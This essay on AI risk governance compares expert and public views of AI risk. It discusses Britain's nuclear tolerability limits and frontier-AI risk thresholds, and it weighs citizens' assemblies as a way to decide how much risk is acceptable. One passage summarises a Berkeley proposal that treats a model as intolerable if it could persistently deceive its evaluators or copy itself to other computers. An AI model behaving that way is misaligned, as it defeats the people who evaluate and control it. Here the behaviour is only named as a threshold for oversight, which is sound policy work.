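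The choice of which experts to ask can affect the answer. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew Research Center study by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the women.

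Experts also struggle to predict how fast AI will improve. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey that began on April 20, 2026, asked how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) predicted 3.5, and the public predicted 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

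Expert opinion is still better than lay opinion on technical questions. But publishing a single verdict would make the field look more settled than it is, which is a reason to publish the experts' evidence and disagreements.

### What the public and AI experts think

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 396 registered US voters with those of 118 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023, each participant rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from loss of privacy to human extinction.

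Voters rated AI risks as more likely and higher in impact than experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. Still, both groups thought that existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would do more damage. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts would leave this to companies.

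The paper concludes that the survey can't show whether voters were too alarmed or experts too complacent. The expert sample is also weak, because fewer than 2% of the 8,000 researchers the team emailed completed the survey. Those who did may have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed.

Newer surveys also find the public gloomier than experts. Pew's 2024 surveys found that 17% of 5,410 US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, against 56% of experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the figures were 42% and 57.5%, but the two studies used different samples, so the public's higher figure may not reflect a real change in opinion. The public in the 2026 survey also expected slower progress than experts did, so its greater pessimism did not come from overestimating the technology. The public's median forecast for when AI would reliably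 complete eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'.

Experts and the public sometimes disagree about policy as well as facts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers. The public supported those too, but also wanted broader ones, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Better forecasts alone wouldn't settle how much support society owes people who lose their jobs.

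Americans are worried about AI, but most don't want to ban it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Asked what companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The poll also found that 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

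The public doesn't reject expertise, either. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports an October poll in which people most trusted independent experts from outside government and industry to regulate AI. By contrast, 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic attributes conflicts over risk largely to distrust, not ignorance. He asked students how imaginary news stories would affect their trust in a nuclear plant. Bad news generally had a much larger effect than good news. The one piece of good news that greatly increased trust was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the power to shut the plant down.

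These surveys have an important limit. None of them asked people to read a risk report and explain what it meant, so they can't show how often the public would misread one. (Citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lot hear evidence before they judge, come closer to testing this.)

### Readers who act for the public

Few people read company accounts, but analysts, journalists and rivals do, and when they find a fraud, the wider public hears about it. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished between "police patrol" oversight of government agencies, in which Congress looks for problems itself, and "fire alarm" oversight, in which it relies on citizens and interest groups to notice problems and complain. Publishing test results allows fire alarm oversight.

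Suppose the developer in the biology trial published its method and the full range of plausible results. An academic could point out that the range extends past the developer's threshold, and a journalist could ask why the developer still rated the risk as low. A campaign group might compare the answer with the developer's safety framework, while a rival's researchers would know whether a larger trial was practical. Voters would only need to learn that the test couldn't rule out a dangerous result, and how the developer responded.

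Public judgment of published results can go badly wrong. In 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that described 12 children and suggested a possible link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Many journalists gave the claim far more weight than 12 cases could support, and vaccination in England fell from about 92% of young children in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had received money through lawyers who were preparing a case against the vaccine's makers. The journal retracted the paper in 2010.

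Readers could have found the sample size in the paper, but not the conflict of interest. Publication therefore needs to include information about the researchers as well as their results. Even then, a correction can take years, and a false alarm may do a lot of harm in the meantime.

For AI, the most common failure is probably that the necessary evidence is never made public. Some of the few people able to review a risk report depend on developers for jobs, money or access. Rival developers may not point out a weakness that their own tests share. Journalists may report an average without the range, or choose the most frightening number. And if AI becomes a party issue, people may trust only the reviewers on their own side.

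### Judging the author of a report

Lippmann thought that outsiders who couldn't judge the merits of a dispute could still look for outward signs of bad faith, such as a refusal to submit a claim to open inquiry. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a fuller answer in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where he suggested that a novice compare how rival experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, what credentials and interests they have, and how often they have been right. He warned that agreement means little if the experts are just repeating one another.

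A risk report would let non-specialists make most of these comparisons if it included:

- **A record of past judgements.** The company would list its earlier predictions, what happened, and any errors it later corrected.
- **Interests and control.** Readers should know who paid for each review, who could edit it and who could veto it.
- **Serious objections.** The report would give the strongest criticism from staff and outside reviewers, with the company's reply to each.
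- **Independent opinions.** It would state which outsiders saw the underlying evidence, and whether they reached their conclusions separately.
- **The size of the risk.** A number or range, with a comparison to a familiar danger, is more useful than "low". If nobody can estimate the risk, the report should admit that.

Comparisons with familiar dangers won't remove every misunderstanding. In experiments that Sunstein describes, people reacted far more strongly to nuclear waste than to radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was identical. The source of the radiation affected their reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When researchers added comparisons with normal risk levels, the source still mattered about as much as a 2,000-fold difference.

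Most of the other items require little technical knowledge. For instance, anyone can understand why it mattered that Anthropic counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no".

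## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Someone who believes every number in a risk report still has to decide whether the risk is worth taking. Suppose everyone agreed that the model in the invented biology trial would add one in a million to the yearly chance of a deadly attack. A patient who hopes the model will help find a cure might want the company to release it, while someone who expects no benefit might object. More volunteers or better graders would not settle their dispute, which is about how much the benefit is worth and whether the company may endanger other people to get it.

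### Two risks with the same expected deaths

Analysts often compare risks by multiplying the number of deaths by their probability. A hypothetical example shows what this calculation omits. Every year a powerful motorcycle kills 100 of its 100,000 riders. An AI model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Both cause an average of 100 deaths a year.

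Over 50 years, the motorcycle would kill about 5,000 people. The AI model would have a 0.05% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and would otherwise kill nobody.

Motorcycle riders know that riding is dangerous and can stop, but most victims of a pandemic caused with the help of an AI model would never have agreed to the risk, and some would never have heard of the model. Riders also get the pleasure of riding, whereas the AI company and its customers would get much of the benefit from the model while people everywhere shared the danger.

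A mistake with the AI model would also be harder to correct. If the motorcycle killed 200 riders one year, its maker could redesign it or the government could ban it, but a ban on the model after the pandemic would come too late. Ten million deaths in one year might overwhelm hospitals and bring down governments, while the motorcycle would do neither because it would take 100,000 years to kill as many people.

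But a person could reasonably prefer the AI model because it will probably kill nobody, while the motorcycle is certain to kill people. Someone else might count every death equally and worry that fear of catastrophe leads governments to neglect ordinary accidents. No measurement could show that either of them is wrong.

### Looking for the answer in past behaviour

A government could try to avoid this argument by looking at the risks people already live with. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, took this approach in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths by trial and error, so he could infer that balance from accident statistics. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. He also found that the risk people accept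 rises with about the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got very different results. Doubling the benefit corresponded to about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and about 64 times for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve depended on only three activities: driving, flying and using electricity. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another method gave about $100. They concluded that the results depended too much on the assumptions, though they noted that Starr had given caveats himself.

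Accident records, however good, show the risks people have put up with, which may be greater than the risks they would have agreed to. Miners may take a dangerous job because it is the only one in town, and people can't reveal a preference about a risk they don't know exists.

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues compared Starr's method with expert judgement and formal calculation. They concluded that all three methods involve value judgements, and that choosing one sends "a distinct message about who should rule and what should matter".

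Fischhoff and colleagues also deny that a single number can express acceptable risk for a whole society, because people are always choosing between alternatives. A one-in-a-million risk might be worth taking if the only other option were worse, but not if an equally useful model carried a tenth of the risk. They advise people to separate facts from values as far as they can, but warn that the two often can't be fully separated. For example, a company that tests its models for help with weapons but not for their effect on jobs has already judged which harms matter.

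### How Britain set its limits

Some democracies have put numbers on the risks they will tolerate. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, England. He thought public opinion should underlie decisions about risk, but that people had too little information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk as a basis for debate.

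The regulator did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), then invited comments and published them all. A second inquiry, led by the barrister Michael Barnes, examined the document while considering a new station at Hinkley Point. HSE issued a revised edition in 1992, with these limits on one person's risk of death.

| Yearly risk of death | What the figure means | Where it came from |
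|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a large group of workers should face | Roughly the most that such groups already accepted, in jobs such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the limit for workers, and about the risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station | Barnes's proposal |
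| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable, so further spending to reduce it is not generally reasonable | About the risk of dying from an electric shock at home |

The regulator distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and trust that someone is controlling it. Even a company that meets the upper limit must therefore keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

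Barnes also suggested limiting the average risk to a plant's workers to 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a regulatory limit because the average depends on which workers are counted. A company could meet the limit by including more office staff.

Accidents that kill many people at once needed a separate limit. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator proposed treating the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure came from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to hazardous industrial plants. Parliament discussed the danger, and after safety improvements ministers judged the remaining risk barely tolerable. Officials then turned that political judgement into a general criterion, but warned that it might not suit very different hazards.

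This was only partly democratic. Officials chose the figures, and they based the limit for workers on the risks workers already faced, so that limit has the same weakness as Starr's method. But they published their reasoning and faced objections at a public inquiry, and ministers answered to Parliament. HSE also accepts that public values can justify a ban when experts think a risk is under control, and cites a rule that keeps people under 18 out of some jobs involving lead.

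The British limits lead to opposite conclusions about the AI model in the earlier example. If an accident with the model killed 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, the average person's risk would be about 1 in 80 million a year, far below the level the regulator calls broadly acceptable. But under the limit on large accidents, if the tolerable chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 10 million people should have a chance of no more than one in a billion a year. The model's chance of causing one is 10,000 times that. Someone has to choose which limit to apply, and that choice determines whether the company may go ahead.

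### Combining analysis with deliberation

*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by the US National Research Council, which advised the federal government on science, described how experts and the public might decide together how much risk is acceptable. Agencies had usually finished their calculations before asking the public to respond. The council's committee recommended an "analytic-deliberative process", in which analysis and discussion inform each other from the start.

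Officials, scientists and the people affected first agree on what the problem is, which options to consider and which harms matter. Analysts then gather evidence on those points. The participants discuss what the evidence means and may ask the analysts new questions. Someone then writes a balanced account of what people know, what is uncertain and where they disagree, and the responsible agency makes the decision.

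In the hypothetical biology trial, outsiders would join before the developer chose its threshold of 30 points. They might ask why the trial tested only written plans, or why it left out people with more training. After seeing that the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points, they might ask for a larger trial before discussing release. The public could then influence what the developer measures, which is impossible once the report is finished.

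This process takes time and goodwill. In 2008 the council reviewed the evidence on public participation in environmental decisions. It concluded that participation usually improved the quality and legitimacy of the decisions when agencies ran it well, but warned that badly run participation could make matters worse.

### Putting a number on AI risk

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes deriving these from risk thresholds, which directly specify the likelihood and severity of harm above which a company must not go ahead.

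Suppose, for example, that society would accept at most a one-in-a-million extra chance each year of a deadly attack by a beginner, and that there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a beginner seriously tries. The model may then raise the beginner's chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000. The developer would still have to work out what gap in the biology trial corresponds to that increase. Its 30-point threshold depends on an answer to that factual question and on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, even if nobody at the company wrote either down.

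Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a bad result, that the risk is acceptable. But it also encourages the company to produce a low risk estimate. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk thresholds to help set them, because AI risk estimates are so unreliable.

Whoever sets a risk threshold also has to decide what it covers. If ten developers each imposed a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1 in 10,000. A limit on each company could allow far more risk than the public would accept from the whole industry. Companies could also all justify behaving recklessly if each counted only the risk it adds to what its rivals will do anyway.

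Borrowing a limit from another industry would not avoid these choices, because limits differ widely even between rich democracies with competent engineers. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances was a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident with 1,000 deaths. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

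In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley propose limits for eight kinds of AI risk. They would treat a model as intolerable if it were substantially more useful than existing sources for planning and carrying out an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, if it could persistently deceive its evaluators, or if it could copy itself to other computers. They want a wide margin of safety and suggest setting some thresholds halfway to the level of a human expert.

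Most of these limits don't specify a probability, so people could still disagree about what "substantially" means. The proposal also includes value judgments that people could dispute. It classes a system that could displace a substantial number of jobs as intolerable if large groups would become poor because society lacked protections such as a basic income. A voter who opposes a basic income might prefer a different remedy. Raman and colleagues think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, while Koessler and colleagues would allow greater risks for greater benefits.

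The Berkeley team held a roundtable and a workshop with people from universities, companies, campaign groups and government. The participants offered more views than one company's staff could, but most already worked on AI policy. The team describes the proposal as a starting point for others' deliberations and says industry should not set the limits alone.

### The case for letting developers decide

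Developers currently decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of taking over life-and-death decisions that belong to the public. They write mainly about military and other safety-critical uses, where they think talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse for lower standards. They cite Starr's later view that a technologist in a democracy should estimate the risk and leave the decision to others.

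Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism of the companies is largely fair, as the vague wording of most safety frameworks shows, but it fits some AI safety researchers less well. Koessler and colleagues, for example, work at an AI governance institute and call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Khlaaf and Myers West also describe past American safety limits as the result of broad democratic deliberation. If Britain is any guide, officials did much of the work of setting those limits and the public mostly commented. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss existential risk as speculative, a judgement that other people might reasonably want to debate.

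There are practical reasons to let developers decide. They understand their models better than anyone else. Every release involves some risk, so someone at the company has to set a limit if the law doesn't. A company can also revise its policy within weeks when a new danger appears, while a legislature may take years.

Expertise alone doesn't entitle developers to decide what risk others must bear. Developers also lack some of the evidence needed to estimate that risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments know more about potential attackers and about weaknesses in a country's defences. A better argument for letting developers decide is that some limit is needed in the meantime, but this supports only a temporary arrangement.

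Companies could also agree on a shared limit so that cautious developers would not fall behind careless ones, but they would still be choosing the limit for everyone else. Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not show how much danger the public should accept in return for that ability.

### What happens when people deliberate

Several organisations have asked members of the public to deliberate about AI. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and health researchers ran two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester. Each had 18 members, chosen to reflect the wider population, who spent five days hearing from experts and discussing the evidence. The jurors considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. They put accuracy first in diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but gave explanations at least as much weight in hiring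 and criminal justice. The regulator drew on the results in its guidance the following year.

Meta and Stanford University ran a much larger exercise, a deliberative poll, in 2023. Representative samples totalling about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States answered a questionnaire about how chatbots should behave, studied balanced material, discussed it in small groups, questioned experts and then answered the questionnaire again. They became somewhat more positive about AI, and most accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations or seem human as long as users knew. Meta chose the topic and did not promise to follow the results.

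The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules that won broad support, about half of which matched ideas in the company's existing rules. Anthropic later added a principle about disability to the rules for its commercial models, so the public had a small influence on a product. But participants voted on short statements online, without hearing evidence or discussing it face to face, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to deliberation.

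In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI over three weekends. EU negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel met too late to influence them.

None of these four exercises asked people how much catastrophic risk a company may impose. South Korea came closer in 2017, with nuclear power. President Moon Jae-in had promised to abandon two partly built reactors, but after taking office he suspended the work and let a citizens' panel advise on whether to resume it. Organisers surveyed about 20,000 people and selected a representative group, of whom 471 completed the process. The participants studied arguments from both sides and met for three days.

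Support for finishing the reactors rose from 37% in the first survey to 60% in the last, largely because undecided people made up their minds. But 53% of participants also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government resumed construction and kept its plan to reduce nuclear power in the long run. Participants had separated the question of finishing these reactors from the question of nuclear power's future, which political parties often treat as one, and they reached a conclusion that the president had not campaigned for.

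Governments don't always follow the advice of citizens' panels. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on "without filter" the proposals of a French climate convention, whose 150 members were chosen by lot, but his government dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

### Objections to public deliberation

AI companies release models every few months, too often for an assembly to consider each one. An assembly could instead help set a limit once and review it every year or two, while a regulator checked individual models against it. The Korean process took about three months. In an emergency, someone would still need the authority to act within hours, and the public could decide in advance who that should be.

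The organisers' power to frame the question is harder to deal with. Fischhoff and colleagues found that the way people define a problem often controls the decision, and that people may not have settled views about new and complicated risks, so small changes in wording can change their answers. Some participants might approve a model if told it had a 99.95% chance of causing no deaths in 50 years, while others might reject the same model if told, just as accurately, that it would cause 5,000 deaths on average.

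Organisers could reduce this danger by having critics and supporters of a release approve the briefing together, and by letting participants call their own witnesses. They could also give different groups different descriptions of the same risk and publish the results. If the groups reached opposite conclusions, legislators should not treat either conclusion as the will of the people. A company that runs its own consultation has an interest in the framing, so an independent body should choose both the question and the participants.

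No national process can settle how much risk is acceptable when the harm could cross borders. The limits for a nuclear plant mostly protect people who live near it, but Koessler and colleagues note that a frontier model could cause harm anywhere in the world. An American assembly can't consent to that risk on behalf of Indonesians. Raman and colleagues add that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one.

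Requiring every country to agree would give each government a veto, including those that don't speak for their own people. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world discussed climate change before a United Nations summit. This shows that such a meeting is possible, but the assembly had no formal power. It would be more practical for the countries where developers operate to count deaths abroad the same as deaths at home when they set a limit, and to publish enough information for other governments to object. This would not amount to consent, but it would be fairer than ignoring foreigners.

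People who are not yet born can't object to risks taken today. They have the most to lose from an irreversible disaster, though they might also lose a lot if excessive caution delayed a cure for a disease. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to make plans as if they were living in 2060, and those residents gave more weight to long-term projects than residents who spoke for themselves. An assembly on AI could try the same exercise. Participants would still be guessing what future people would want, so the exercise would mainly remind them that those people will exist.

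Critics can also argue that democracies already have elected legislatures to settle disputes about values. A legislature has an advantage over any panel chosen by lot because voters can remove legislators. HSE likewise concluded that decisions about major risks belong to public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes. A legislature should therefore make the final decision, with an assembly advising it.

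But legislatures have mostly left this decision to others. California's law requires companies to publish their thresholds but does not set any, and the stronger bills before Congress have not passed. Elections reveal little about how much AI risk voters would accept, since few people choose a candidate on that issue. An assembly could tell legislators what a representative group of citizens thought after hearing the evidence, which neither an election nor an ordinary opinion poll can do.

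### What participants would need to see

If a panel were asked whether a company should release the model in the biology trial, a statement that the risk is low would help it very little. Its members would need the two scores, the range of 4 to 36 points and an explanation of the software fault. They would also need to know how the developer chose 30 points, and how much it thinks a gap of that size would change the yearly chance of an attack. If experts gave very different estimates, the panel should hear from several of them.

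Much of the other evidence participants would need is unrelated to biology, such as who would gain from a release, what would be lost by delaying it three months, and whether a better safeguard was available. They should also ask whether the company could withdraw the model after a mistake, which it could not do once people had downloaded copies. They would not need the test questions or transcripts, so most of this information would be of little use to an attacker.

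Companies publish some of this information now, but an assembly would have to ask for the rest, and today the company could refuse. If the organisers accepted a summary instead, participants would be judging the company's account of the risk. A law creating an assembly would therefore have to give it a right to see the evidence and let an independent expert read any passages that had to stay secret.

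People outside the panel would need most of the same evidence. The Korean participants made up about one in 100,000 of the country's population, but the result affected everyone else too. People can more easily accept the judgement of such a small group if they can read the evidence it used and its reasons for the decision.
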